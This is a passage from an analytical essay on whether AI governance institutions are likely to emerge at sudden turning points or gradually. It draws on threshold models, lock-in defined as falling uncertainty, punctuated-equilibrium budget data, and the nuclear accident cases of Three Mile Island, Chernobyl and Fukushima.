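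A policy window also need not be a critical juncture. A parliament can use one to pass a law that the next parliament repeals.

### Turning points without a shock

Collier and Munck allow for junctures that no shock precedes. The sociologist Mark Granovetter had already shown, in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), how a very small cause can produce a large change. He studied choices between two options whose costs and benefits depend on how many other people choose each one. A person's threshold is the number, or share, of others who must act before she does. Granovetter used riots as his main example, but he thought the model could also apply to strikes, migration and leaving a boring lecture.

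In a hypothetical crowd of 100 people, each person will riot once a certain number of others are rioting. This threshold is 0 for one person, 1 for another, 2 for a third, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 sees one rioter and joins, which is enough for the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting.

If the person whose threshold is 1 is replaced by someone whose threshold is 2, the first person breaks a window, nobody joins in, and the riot ends, even though the average threshold has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51. Granovetter joked that newspapers would report a crowd of radicals in the first case and a demented troublemaker among solid citizens in the second.

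In general, let F(x) be the share of people whose threshold is x or less, and r(t) the share who have joined by step t. Then r(t + 1) = F(r(t)), and the growth stops when F(r) = r. After the first window breaks, 1% of the crowd is rioting. In the original crowd, 2% of people have a threshold of 1% or less, so the riot grows. In the altered crowd only 1% do, so no one else joins.

Late steps matter more here than in the Pólya urn. If the person with a threshold of 60 had a threshold of 61 instead, the riot would stop at 60 people, so a change in one person late in the sequence would still keep 39 others from joining.

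States deciding whether to join a treaty can face a similar problem. Limits on AI development would put a country at a disadvantage if its rivals stayed out, so each government might wait until enough others had joined. If 100 states each required a different number of other members, from 0 to 99, all of them would eventually join. But if the state that required one other member began to require two, only the state that required none would join. Only one government would have changed its position, but diplomats might blame a general lack of political will.

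An entry clause could solve this particular problem by making the treaty binding only once three states have ratified it. The two states that each want two partners can then ratify safely, because neither is bound unless the other and the first state also ratify. That gives the treaty three members, which is enough for the state with a threshold of 3 to join, and the rest follow. The wording of an entry clause could therefore determine whether the treaty has one member or a hundred, without a disaster or a change in any state's preferences.

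The extreme sensitivity depends on people following their thresholds exactly. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, simulated crowds whose members sometimes acted too early or too late. With an average error rate of about 3%, most of the unpredictability disappeared, because someone was likely to act on impulse and keep the cascade going. Random behaviour had much larger effects in bigger groups, so it would probably do less to rescue a treaty among the few states that can build advanced AI.

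The simple model also counts everyone equally, whereas a government considering limits on AI would care a great deal about which states had joined. Capoccia and Kelemen similarly complain that theories of small accidents tend to hide differences in power. Still, the model shows that a state can briefly have enormous influence because of its place in the sequence. This influence may go unnoticed at the time because thresholds are hard to observe, perhaps even for the governments that hold them.

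### Constitutional moments

The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman describes turning points in American constitutional history, which he calls constitutional moments. Politicians ordinarily compete under settled rules, but in a constitutional moment a mobilised public changes those rules, sometimes without following the formal amendment procedure. His examples include Reconstruction after the Civil War and the New Deal of the 1930s. Capoccia and Kelemen treat these moments as critical junctures and note that they could last up to a decade.

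A sequence of essays on the Effective Altruism Forum applies the term "constitutional moment" to AI and uses it much more broadly, to mean any period in which people radically renegotiate the basic norms and institutions of their society, whether or not they write anything down. People in the first permanent settlements may have lived through one without recognising it. According to the essays, AI is likely to bring about such a moment because it could change many areas of life at once and spread unusually fast. It could also concentrate power by reducing leaders' dependence on the millions of people who now carry out their decisions and supply economic and military strength.

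The author allows such a moment to last for years, decades or even centuries. It can still be a turning point if it is short relative to the period it shapes. A thirty-year moment that shaped the next three hundred years would have the same temporal leverage as a one-year moment that shaped the next ten. But Capoccia and Kelemen doubt that people stay unusually free for very long, and they suggest using a different model of change when a supposed juncture lasts too long. If the choices in year 25 depend mainly on what people did in the first 24 years, step-by-step growth describes the period better, and several centuries is too long to count as a moment at all.

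So the broader usage is a claim about how deep the change will go, and it implies little about when the decisive choices will come. Someone could accept that AI requires a new social contract and still expect people to work it out through thirty years of ordinary politics.

### Picking turning points in hindsight

A turning point is easy to find once the outcome is known, because thousands of decisions come before any outcome and some of them will seem to point toward it.

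Capoccia and Kelemen respond by limiting which counterfactuals to use. A good counterfactual changes as little of the record as possible. Ideally, it uses an option that the people in charge considered and narrowly rejected. Minutes and letters may document that option as well as the one they chose. A good counterfactual should also trace consequences only for as long as other things could plausibly have stayed the same. This last rule is sensible but awkward for a theory about long legacies. Historians can say a fair amount about what a military government in Berlin would have done in 1933, but much less about how it would have affected Germany in 1990.

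Collier and Munck divide the claim into five steps and look for evidence at each one. In the Latin American study, the antecedent conditions included how firmly landowners controlled rural workers. A cleavage then opened as class conflict and strikes grew in the cities. The critical juncture was the period when each state first legalised unions and tried to shape them. The mechanisms of production were the often messy steps between the juncture and its result. The legacy was lasting ties between unions, parties and governments.

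The fourth step makes recent events hardest to judge. A move to the left could provoke a military coup, and the return of democracy could then bring a settlement nearer the centre. An observer who judged the outcome just after the coup would have mistaken a passing reaction for the legacy. Scholars disagree about how long to wait. Kenneth Roberts argued that the market reforms of the 1980s and 1990s were a critical juncture for Latin American party systems, but in 2017 two of his colleagues still thought it was too early to tell.

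By that standard, nobody can yet know whether a recent AI law marks a critical juncture. Capoccia and Kelemen's definition is more useful to people living through events, because it concerns which options are open and how likely a choice is to matter. But it also requires effects that last much longer than the juncture, which people can only predict while events are unfolding. The objection is therefore weaker against well-documented history than against confident claims that a turning point is happening now.

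### Whether earlier conditions do the real work

Another worry is that the choices made during a juncture have little effect. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, whom Capoccia discusses, describe junctures as shocks that magnify small differences already present between countries. Dan Slater and Erica Simmons argue that "critical antecedents" help shape the long-term result. The Latin American study gives them some support, because differences in landowners' power substantially matched differences in how states later treated labour. If the earlier differences explain where each country ended up, studying the decisive meetings adds little to the explanation.

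Collier and Munck treat both antecedent conditions and what they call constant causes as rival explanations that researchers have to test. A constant cause produces a stable pattern by operating year after year. For example, workers in Latin America's isolated mines and oilfields often went on strike. Where such sites dominated exports, a country's long record of strikes might have been caused more by these sites than by anything a government did when it legalised unions.

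In *The Logic of Critical Event Analysis*, García-Montoya and Mahoney similarly count an event as critical only if it was both unexpected and causally important. The rival explanation they would check is the gradualist one, in which many small, unremarkable causes push the same way. They think many outcomes have no critical event behind them.

Capoccia replies that favourable conditions do not produce institutions on their own. Politicians may fail to mobilise the people who would support a change, or they may try and narrowly fail. Bargaining can also lead to a result that no participant wanted. He cites Thomas Ertman's work on Britain's Reform Act of 1832. People had been demanding parliamentary reform since the mid-eighteenth century, and the religious and political divisions behind it had been prominent for decades. Ertman argues that pressure for reform rose and fell rather than building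 steadily until Parliament gave way. In his account, reform came when it did because of a series of decisions between 1827 and 1835, including personal choices by Robert Peel and the Duke of Wellington.

This is good evidence that demand for reform was not enough to produce it. It is weaker evidence that the choices were independent of their circumstances, because Ertman also found that demand rose in periods of economic distress. In Soifer's terms, economic distress could have helped make reform possible, while Peel, Wellington and their opponents determined which reform Britain got.

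## How to tell the two patterns apart

The Reform Act of 1832 is hard to classify because both outside pressure and the choices of a few politicians helped to produce it. In *Explanations of Institutional Change*, Gerschewski (2021) sorts out such cases by asking whether a cause comes from inside or outside the institution and whether it works suddenly or gradually.

### Where a cause comes from and how fast it works

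Gerschewski argues that research on institutions has concentrated on two of the four possible combinations, sudden shocks from outside and gradual change from inside. He calls the other two, gradual change from outside and sudden change from inside, the "missing diagonal" of his table. All four have plausible examples.

| | Sudden | Gradual |
|---|---|---|
| **From outside** | Spanish conquistadors and their native allies conquer the Aztec empire | Soviet party members see that people in freer countries are richer and happier, and lose faith in communism |
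| **From inside** | A dictator dies, and his successor abandons his policies | Elected South Korean governments use old laws against their critics |

The Aztec and Soviet examples come from *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022), which lists reasons why past governments did not last. Its source for the Soviet example is the economist Bryan Caplan, who also argues that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. It is unclear how much succession matters in general. The paper also cites Anders Sandberg's estimate that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged.

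The South Korean example comes from Gerschewski's *Erosion or decay?* (2021), a companion paper about democracies becoming less democratic. It calls gradual damage from outside "erosion" and gradual damage from inside "decay". Defamation indictments doubled under President Lee Myung-bak. Gerschewski counts this as decay because South Korean governments used powers that the country's laws already gave them.

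Whether a cause is inside or outside an institution depends on how the observer defines the institution. A dictator's death is an inside cause if the institution is a regime built around one man with no agreed way to replace him. Someone studying only the country's tax office would treat the same death as an outside shock. Outside causes can also be domestic, since Gerschewski counts a country's own army or church as an outside force when it undermines elections. In AI governance, the safety tests that companies run voluntarily are outside the institution if it is defined as a statute, but inside it if it is defined as everything that shapes how companies release AI models.

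A slow cause can have a sudden effect. Gerschewski notes that some processes build up unnoticed until they cross a threshold and become visible. He distinguishes a process's duration (how long it lasts), tempo (how much changes in each period) and acceleration (how the tempo changes).

Suppose one agency hires ten inspectors a year for six years, and another hires 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and then 32. They end up with almost the same number, 60 and 63, but the second agency hired more than half of its inspectors in the last year. Someone who first noticed the second agency that year might look for a crisis to explain the expansion, even though its hiring had doubled every year from the start.

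Gerschewski suspects that decay tends to speed up because it often reinforces itself, while erosion keeps a steadier pace. He presents this as a hypothesis that still needs testing. If it is right, acceleration would be weak evidence of an outside shock and might even be a reason to look for feedback inside the institution.

### Lock-in as a fall in uncertainty

We can know how fast an institution changed without knowing when its future became settled. Finnveden and colleagues define a feature of the world as locked in at a particular time if there was notable uncertainty before then about how it would turn out in the long run, and significantly less afterwards because far fewer outcomes still had a real chance.

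Uncertainty here means that of an imagined observer, not that of the general public. The observer has watched millions of civilisations like ours but still has to treat some things, such as the weather, as random. Suppose two governments secretly divide up control of a technology in March, and a newspaper publishes the agreement in October. The public's uncertainty falls in October, but most of the lock-in happened in March.

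Toby Ord's *The Precipice* describes lock-in as key aspects of a civilisation's future becoming almost impossible to change. Finnveden and colleagues rejected this definition because whether a change is possible depends on who is supposed to be able to make it. A ruling party might be able to hold free elections and still be certain never to do so. They acknowledge that their own definition has the drawback of treating a society that rashly fixes its first idea the same way as one that has thought for centuries and is unlikely to change its mind.

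Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) calls this the best definition of lock-in its author knows of, but points out that it sets no clear threshold for how much uncertainty is "notable" or how large a fall is "significant". Lock-in is therefore basically a large amount of predictable path dependence. Under this definition, a country's government could also keep changing dramatically after a lock-in event, as long as that event still strongly affected where the country ended up.

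A simple calculation can make the definition more concrete. This measure is an illustration and does not come from Finnveden and colleagues. If the possible regimes have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the uncertainty in bits is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Four equally likely regimes give 2 bits, because it takes two yes-or-no questions to find out which of them will win. If one regime's chance rises to 92.5% and the other three have 2.5% each, the uncertainty is about 0.5 bits. Here are two ways to get from 2 bits to 0.5 in five years:

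| | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Largest step as share of total fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Even path** | 2.00 | 1.70 | 1.40 | 1.10 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 20% |
| **Uneven path** | 2.00 | 1.95 | 1.90 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 90% |

The 1.5 bits fall by 0.3 each year on the even path, but by 1.35 in the third year alone on the uneven path. We could reasonably call the first path gradual and the second a turning point.

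But the answer depends on the unit of time. If someone measures only at the start and end of the five years, each path has one step, which is 100% of the fall. If the third year's fall was spread evenly over twelve months and someone measures the uneven path by the month, the largest step is only 7.5% of the total. A historian of the century and a diplomat who worked through that year could therefore agree about what happened but disagree about whether it was a turning point. Anyone who claims that governance emerged gradually or suddenly should say whether they are counting in months, years or decades.

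The measure can also miss a change in which outcome is most likely. If a war raises one regime's chance from 2.5% to 92.5% and lowers the old favourite's from 92.5% to 2.5%, the uncertainty is still 0.5 bits. Capoccia and Kelemen's score would register the change because it tracks the probability of one particular outcome. Yearly measurements would also miss a brief rise in uncertainty, such as a month-long one caused by a failed coup. And the probabilities are guesses, too rough to distinguish a largest step of 60% from one of 65%.

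Large lock-in can also happen through small steps. Finnveden and colleagues describe a group that first makes its society stable for a few decades, then learns how to do so for a few hundred years, and becomes more confident of its values along the way. Even if those values ended up extremely stable, there might be no sharp point at which they were locked in.

### Removing the event, then removing the groundwork

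Nobody can observe the probabilities directly, so historians often try to judge an event by imagining what would have happened without it. Finnveden and colleagues, drawing on the writer Jared Diamond, mention that Japan almost completely suppressed the use of guns while it was isolated. After an American fleet visited in 1853, the Japanese government adopted guns again, presumably because it feared conflict with well-armed outsiders.

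Without that fleet, Japan might have kept its policy for a few more years. But other countries also had modern navies, and a visit from one of them could have had the same effect. The American visit may explain when Japan rearmed much better than why it did.

Removing an event can change whether an institution appears, when it appears or what form it takes. People who call an event a turning point often have evidence for only one of these. Suppose an accident leads a country to start licensing AI companies in 2028, and without the accident it would have adopted the same system in 2031. Over a century, the three-year difference would be small, unless a company became too powerful to license during that time.

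The reverse test checks whether the event would have been enough to produce the institution without the preparation that came before it, such as draft laws, trained staff and a public already worried about the problem.

An event and its groundwork can each be essential, which makes it impossible to divide the credit between them. Suppose a country has a 5% chance of passing a strong AI law within a decade with neither a disaster nor a prepared bill, a 10% chance with only one of them, and a 60% chance with both. Removing either one when both are present lowers the chance by 50 percentage points. But together they raise it by only 55 points, so they can't be responsible for 50 points each. Someone who credits the disaster and someone who credits the years of drafting could both have good evidence without refuting each other.

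The tests can also make important causes look unimportant. If either a disaster or a prepared bill is enough to bring the chance to 60%, removing one of them makes no difference. Someone would have to remove both to see that they mattered.

It is usually harder to imagine history without the groundwork than without a particular event. Changing one vote leaves most of history unchanged, but removing ten years of committee work also removes the careers, friendships and quarrels that came out of it. Comparing countries that went through the same shock with different preparations is probably more informative. Even then, a country with a bill ready may also have a more capable government in general, which could explain some of the difference in outcomes.

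### Looking for a break in a series

Statisticians can look for a turning point in a series, such as the number of AI inspections each year. They fit one trend to the whole series, then fit separate trends before and after a chosen date. If the two trends match the data much better than the single trend, the series may have a structural break at that date. If they try every possible date, they need stronger evidence, because some date will usually look like a break by chance.

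A break in the data can show when the measured activity changed pace, which is useful for checking people's memories. If a government claims that its new law transformed inspections, but inspections rose no faster after the law than in the six years before it, the claim is doubtful. A break can't show what caused the change or whether it will last. For example, inspections might double because of a temporary grant and halve when the money runs out.

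The chart's scale also affects whether growth looks gradual or sudden. On an ordinary chart, the hiring of the agency that took on 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 inspectors appears to surge at the end. On a chart where each step up the axis means a doubling, it is a straight line. Both charts are accurate, but the ordinary one better shows when companies would have noticed the inspectors, while the doubling one better shows whether the process behind the hiring changed.

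A count of AI laws might also respond late to change. Gerschewski sees this problem in a proposal by the political scientists Croissant and Haynes to date the start of a democratic regression by a 10% fall in indices of democracy. He points out that these indices combine so much information that profound changes have already taken hold by the time the indices move.

### Many tiny changes and a few huge ones

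A different approach looks at the sizes of the changes rather than their dates. It comes from research on punctuated equilibrium, the theory that public policy usually changes very little and occasionally changes a great deal. According to the theory, a government can't attend to everything at once, so it neglects most problems while they grow and may make a big correction when it finally turns to one. Jones and Baumgartner (2005) used this idea to explain both small and large changes with a single model of decision-making.

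*Explaining Punctuations* (Baumgartner and Epp, 2013) updates the data from an earlier test of the theory on the United States federal budget, covering 3,581 annual changes in categories of spending between 1947 and 2009. There were far more tiny changes and far more huge ones than a bell curve would produce, and fewer moderate ones. Under a bell curve, many changes would have been small, a fair number moderate, and almost none enormous.

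L-kurtosis measures this pattern. It is 0.123 for a bell curve and rises as more of the changes are very close to the centre or very far from it. For the federal budget it was 0.571. *A general empirical law of public budgets* (2009) found that budgets in many Western democracies also mostly changed in small steps, with occasional large changes, under both parliamentary and presidential governments.

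The budget data are strong evidence against the idea that governments adjust their spending smoothly as conditions change, but they don't support the conclusion that institutions are founded in rare decisive moments.

A founding moment should stand out from other periods, but the largest budget changes were spread over the whole period studied. Baumgartner and Epp ranked all the changes from the biggest cut to the biggest increase and labelled the top 5% and the bottom 5% "punctuations", 360 in all. They found that punctuations were fairly evenly distributed from 1947 to 2009, apart from a spike in increases in 2009, the year of the stimulus package. Punctuations were also about as common in presidents' first budget years (about 10.1% of changes) as in later years (10.0%).

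The shape of the distribution also doesn't depend on the order of the changes. Shuffling the 62 years or so of changes would leave the L-kurtosis the same, so it can't show whether a large change came early, whether later changes built on it, or whether Congress reversed it a year later. Disaster relief had at least 11 extreme increases and 15 extreme cuts, as one would expect if spending rises after a hurricane and falls once the repairs are paid for. Most of these changes, though very large, probably had little lasting effect.

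Looking only for very large annual changes would turn up disaster relief but miss some of the most important growth. Social Security had no punctuations in the whole period, yet it grew into one of the largest items in the federal budget. A programme that grows by 7% a year nearly doubles in ten years and almost quadruples in twenty, without an exceptional increase in any single year.

The pattern can also come from causes that have little to do with founding institutions. Spending tied to hurricane damage will jump from year to year as the damage does, while spending tied to the number of older Americans will change slowly. Baumgartner and Epp found lower L-kurtosis in mandatory programmes (0.454) than in discretionary domestic spending (0.579) or defence (0.622). When researchers combine stable and volatile categories in one chart, the combined distribution can have a high peak and long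 tails even if each category follows a bell curve.

Decision-making rules also matter. Baumgartner and colleagues (2009) compared institutions within several countries and found that kurtosis was higher where decisions were harder to make. When a change needs many votes and approvals, small adjustments may not be worth the trouble, so people wait until they need a big one. A legislature like this would keep producing sudden changes for as long as its rules stayed the same, even if no new institution formed.

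*How Robust are Distributional Findings of Punctuated Equilibrium* describes the move from studying history to studying distributions as a trade-off. The advantage is that researchers can cover an entire budget instead of choosing a few dramatic cases, and can compare countries. Fatke, Breunig and Jones (2020), in *How to Assess Power Law Behavior Using Stochastic Process Methods*, warn against assuming that budget changes follow a power law, a simple formula for how quickly large changes become rarer, because the usual charts can mislead. Jones had helped develop the budget research, so the warning comes from someone sympathetic to it.

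If most AI laws turn out to be minor and a few sweeping, that will show only that rule-making is uneven. Finding out whether a sweeping law was a turning point will still require looking at what came before it and how much of it survived.

### Signs of gradual change

Gradual change needs positive evidence too. A series of small reforms may not add up to a larger change, just as a single big law may not be a turning point. Terms for gradual change such as "layering" and "drift" are metaphors, and two researchers can apply them differently to the same law unless they agree on what observations each term requires. *From Metaphors to Measures* (Rocco and Thurston, 2014) proposes observable indicators of gradual institutional change to address this problem.

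The South Korean case shows how indictments can serve as an indicator. The governments there didn't need to write a new defamation law, so counting statutes would have missed the change. The number of indictments showed that prosecutors were using an existing law more aggressively. Prosecutions under the National Security Law followed a similar pattern, declining greatly under the liberal governments of 1998 to 2007 and rising sharply when Lee took office.

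The following indicators for AI rules are examples in the same spirit:

- For layering, a researcher could record how much of companies' safety work comes from new rules and how much from the older ones beside them. Layering is transforming the system if the new rules account for a growing share while the old ones remain in force.
- For drift, suppose a law covers only AI models trained with more than a fixed amount of computation. A researcher could record what share of the most capable models it covers each year. If better methods let companies build equally capable models with less computation, the law will cover fewer of them although nobody has amended it.
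- For conversion, the thing to count is how often courts or agencies use an old law for a new purpose, such as applying a consumer protection law to a chatbot's medical advice.
- For displacement, a researcher could follow how many companies leave an old certification scheme for a competing one.

These indicators work best when someone chooses them in advance, because anyone who favours the gradual account could always find one series in a hundred that had been rising for years. They also need a direction and an end point, since ten small rules with conflicting aims don't amount to the gradual emergence of an institution.

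### Why people misjudge turning points

Hindsight bias makes a known outcome seem more predictable than it was. It makes turning points look less important, because the losing options seem never to have had a chance. If four regimes were equally likely, the uncertainty was 2 bits. Someone who remembers only two of them as serious possibilities will put it at 1 bit. If 0.5 bits remain at the end, that person will think the uncertainty fell by 0.5 bits when it fell by 1.5.

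People also like stories with a date, which has the opposite effect. They remember the night a parliament voted more easily than the eleven years its officials spent on definitions. The best protection against both mistakes is a forecast made before the outcome was known. A forecast that gave the eventual winner a 30% chance is much better evidence than a participant's later recollection that everybody knew what would happen.

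Selecting cases by outcome causes a different problem, because it can exaggerate how often crises create institutions. Suppose a researcher finds 20 lasting regulatory regimes, and 16 of them (80%) followed a crisis. If there were 200 crises altogether, only 8% of them led to a lasting regime. Someone who has just lived through a crisis and wants to know what will happen next needs the 8% figure. Gradualists who study only surviving agencies also need to count the ones that did not survive.

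The frequency of crises also matters. If a field has a serious accident in half of all years, at random, the chance of at least one accident in the five years before a law is 1 − (1/2)⁵, or about 97%. Nearly every law would follow an accident even if accidents had no effect on legislation. To show that accidents matter, a researcher would have to find that laws are more common after accidents than at other times, or find documents showing that an accident changed legislators' minds.

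People living through a possible turning point also can't yet know what will last. The Nazis called their regime the "Thousand-Year Reich", but it lasted 12 years. The Egyptian pharaoh Akhenaten stopped the worship of gods other than Aten and, as Finnveden and colleagues mention, built monuments with names like "Sturdy are the Monuments of the Sun Disc Forever". An Egyptian who saw them go up could reasonably have thought that religion had changed for good, but after Akhenaten died, the traditional practices gradually returned and people demolished many of the monuments.

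It is probably just as easy to make the opposite mistake and overlook a choice that will last. The Pólya urn's early draws look like all the others, and Article 177 of the Treaty of Rome looked like a technical clause. Since people at the time can only predict whether a choice will last, it makes sense for them to give a probability and to say what would change their minds.

### A checklist for judging cases

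1. Name the institution or power structure, and say exactly what about it is supposed to have been settled.
2. State the unit of time and the length of the whole period.
3. Ask which outcomes were still possible before the supposed turning point and which were possible afterwards, using evidence from the time wherever it exists.
4. Separate the source of the cause from its speed, and both of them from the speed of the result.
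5. Remove the event. Would the same institution have appeared anyway, perhaps later or in a weaker form?
6. Put the event back and remove the groundwork. Would the event have been enough?
7. Check whether the result survived once the crisis had passed and its first supporters had left.
8. Look for similar crises that changed nothing and similar small beginnings that came to nothing.

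## Rules made after accidents and crises

People who expect a turning point in AI governance often cite nuclear accidents, the ozone hole and the 2008 financial crisis, after which governments quickly adopted rules they had put off for years. Gradualists can cite the same events, because in most cases someone had already written much of what governments adopted. To judge how much the event and the earlier work each contributed, we can imagine history without one and then without the other.

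### The argument for preparing for an AI crisis

In March 2026, Wilkinson and colleagues argued from four premises that binding international rules on AI may have to wait for a crisis.

Their first premise is that coordination is blocked. The United States is home to many of the largest AI companies and can regulate them itself, so it has little to gain from a treaty that limits them. China can't accept inspections that would give outsiders access to its models' weights, the trained numbers that make a model work. Smaller countries mostly want investment and access to AI. Regulators also have far less money than the companies. The EU set aside €1 billion to implement and enforce its AI Act, while industry estimates put the largest cloud companies' capital spending at $527 billion for 2026.

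The second premise is that a crisis makes inaction riskier for politicians. They risk little by postponing an AI treaty today, but postponing one after AI failures had frozen financial markets might do them serious political harm. The third is that vetoes weaken in an emergency, when a few ministers, central bankers or technical experts can take decisions that others would normally block. The last is that those who have prepared shape the result. The opportunity lasts only until attention shifts and opponents regroup, so governments without a plan tend to end up with rules that others wrote.

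Each premise could fail even if the earlier ones held. An AI-assisted attack by one country on another would make inaction dangerous, but the victim might build more AI weapons instead of accepting limits. If the second, third and fourth premises each had a 70% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, all three would hold only about a third of the time.

Wilkinson and colleagues accept that many crises bring no lasting change. They think a lasting response is most likely when the problem is undeniable, the harm falls on all the major powers about equally, the affected field already has trusted experts, and an existing body can coordinate the response. Even then, governments and companies need a continuing reason to cooperate once the fear has faded.

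They therefore want states to draft treaties before a crisis. Governments would settle the scope, main obligations and technical language in advance, and leave the hardest questions about enforcement and costs until they adopted the text. The treaty would be modular, so negotiators could use one part after a biological attack and another after a financial collapse. It would also rely on existing enforcement bodies where possible. Postponing decisions about enforcement makes drafting easier, but negotiators would then have to do the hardest bargaining in the weeks when they are shortest of time.

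Their example of a ready-made text is the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which added a phase-down of hydrofluorocarbons, a group of refrigerant gases, to the treaty on the ozone layer. An American-led draft was ready years before enough governments supported it. This is good evidence that drafting early saves time. But Kigali amended a treaty that was almost thirty years old, and it didn't follow a disaster, so a gradualist could also cite it as evidence of gradual change.

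### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a cooling fault, made worse by operators' mistakes, caused a partial meltdown of one reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Very little radiation escaped and nobody died at the time, but about 140,000 people left their homes. Two weeks later, President Carter appointed a commission of inquiry, which reported on 30 October (President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, 1979). In December, the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), acting on the commission's recommendation, according to Claims Journal (2010).

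INPO inspects plants, writes detailed evaluations and shares performance figures among its members, so the head of a badly run plant has to face the other companies' executives. Those executives have a strong reason to care, because an accident at any plant could turn the public against all the companies. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* draws on more than a hundred interviews to describe how INPO changed the industry, whose safety practices before the accident he found appalling.

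The companies also depended on one another's safety before 1979, but they hadn't set up anything like INPO. This suggests that without the accident, INPO would have come much later, if at all. Offshore drilling is a useful comparison, which the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling described after the 2010 blowout in the Gulf of Mexico. After the Piper Alpha rig exploded in the North Sea in the late 1980s, Britain began requiring drilling companies to show that they had a complete system for managing safety. American regulators proposed something similar in the early 2000s, but the industry's trade association opposed it and favoured voluntary practices. The US government announced a mandatory rule in September 2010, five months after the blowout and almost two decades after Britain's. Many companies in the Gulf were already working this way in the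 North Sea, so the method was available before the blowout.

Earlier groundwork mattered less after the Three Mile Island accident than in most of the other cases. The industry set up a new body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), within nine months. INPO did have some advantages, including a federal regulator that could punish companies and a fairly small number of plant owners.

Rules can come even faster when one organisation can order them. In 1963, the American submarine *Thresher* sank with 129 people aboard, and the Navy created a new safety certification system within 54 days. Since 1915, the Navy had lost a submarine to causes other than combat about every three years. By the time the oil spill commission reported, it had lost no submarine certified under the new system. But the Navy didn't need another country's consent, so its response provides little evidence of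 how quickly states could agree on AI.

The Three Mile Island accident led the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a body affiliated with the United Nations, to re-examine how countries would help and inform one another in an emergency. But no treaty followed. The radiation had stayed in the United States, and Americans could fix the failures with their own laws.

### Chernobyl

Reactor 4 at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government said nothing until workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation two days later. On 21 May, the IAEA's board commissioned two treaties, one requiring countries to report nuclear accidents and the other organising emergency help. Experts from 62 countries finished the drafts by mid-August. The Los Angeles Times article *2 Pacts Approved to Handle Nuclear Accidents* (1986) reported that 94 government delegations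 accepted them by consensus on 26 September, and that 50 countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, signed immediately.

The two treaties came within five months of the disaster, but the IAEA had been working on the subject since 1959, when it adopted a plan for helping member states after an accident. Four Nordic countries signed an assistance agreement with the agency in 1963, and it circulated model agreements in 1967. In February 1982, its board asked for a study of how countries could help one another. The results were the IAEA's *Guidelines for Mutual Emergency Assistance Arrangements* (1984) and *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (1985). Soviet experts took part in both projects.

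The negotiators of 1986 largely turned existing advice into law. The 1985 guidelines called on governments to report a release that might cross a border and could be of "radiological safety significance" to another country, and to notify their neighbours "forthwith". The notification treaty used the same standard and both expressions. The 1984 guidelines had already covered most of what went into the assistance treaty, including legal immunity for foreign helpers and repayment of their costs.

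That change was important. Hans Blix, who led the IAEA, told reporters that "there is a difference between guidelines and an obligation". The agency's other treaties give some idea of how long it might have taken without Chernobyl. These dates come from Watanabe, in *Multilateral conventions*, an article in the agency's bulletin:

| Treaty | Adopted | In force |
|---|---|---|
| **Liability for nuclear damage** | 1963 | 1977 |
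| **Physical protection of nuclear material** | 1979 | February 1987 |
| **Notification of accidents** | 26 September 1986 | 27 October 1986 |
| **Assistance after accidents** | 26 September 1986 | 26 February 1987 |

The closest comparison is the treaty on physical protection, which is meant to prevent the theft of nuclear material. It also began as IAEA recommendations, issued in 1972, and came into force fifteen years later. If the 1985 guidelines had taken as long to become binding, countries would have had no duty to report accidents until about 2000. The comparison is rough, partly because the notification treaty needed only three states to bring it into force, while the physical protection treaty needed 21. Still, a delay of many years seems likely, and governments might never have made the guidelines binding.

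Without the IAEA, a quick treaty would have been much less likely. The Soviet government and Western states might each have refused to attend a conference called by the other, and governments would also have had to choose experts whom both sides trusted. New forums can work quickly, as when a group of states later negotiated a ban on landmines in 14 months. But the United States, Russia and China stayed out of that treaty, and a notification treaty without the Soviet Union would have left out the country whose silence had caused the problem.

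The IAEA's earlier work explains most of the text and much of the speed, while the Chernobyl disaster explains why governments accepted an obligation in 1986. The two causes are hard to separate, because the IAEA did some of that work in response to an earlier accident, Three Mile Island.

Even after the disaster, the negotiators didn't get everything they wanted. The Netherlands called for governments to report any accident that required an emergency response outside the plant, whether or not radiation seemed likely to cross a border. The conference referred this and other stronger proposals to the IAEA's board for later discussion. Blix described the result as the common denominator achievable that day. The head of the Soviet delegation said his government had delayed in April because it hadn't realised the contamination would leave the country. If that was true, the new treaty might have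 allowed the same delay.

### An international version of INPO

After Chernobyl, nuclear operators also founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), in Moscow on 15 May 1989, in response to the accident. Many of WANO's programmes followed INPO's model, according to World Nuclear News' *Two decades of WANO*. WANO says in its own history that Chernobyl ended operators' illusion that they could work only within their own companies or countries.

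The origins of the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) show both gradual development and a turning point. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) had existed for more than six years when Chernobyl exploded, but nobody had turned it into a worldwide body. After the accident, operators took three years to create WANO, even with INPO as a model. WANO has outlasted the alarm that led to it, and now has more than 125 members, which run over 460 reactors.

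### Fukushima

In March 2011, a tsunami cut off the cooling at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. The accident has the same rating as Chernobyl, the highest on the international scale of nuclear accidents. This time, governments agreed only to a non-binding action plan.

At the time of the Fukushima accident, the IAEA had 25 more years of experience than it had at Chernobyl, and the source of the radiation was clear. A capable institution and a clear cause were not enough to produce a similar treaty. A plausible explanation is that Chernobyl had exposed an obvious gap in the law, since no worldwide treaty required governments to warn their neighbours, and the 1986 treaty had filled it. Fukushima didn't expose a gap that was as easy to fill. Most of the damage was also in Japan, so other governments had less reason to give up control over their own plants.

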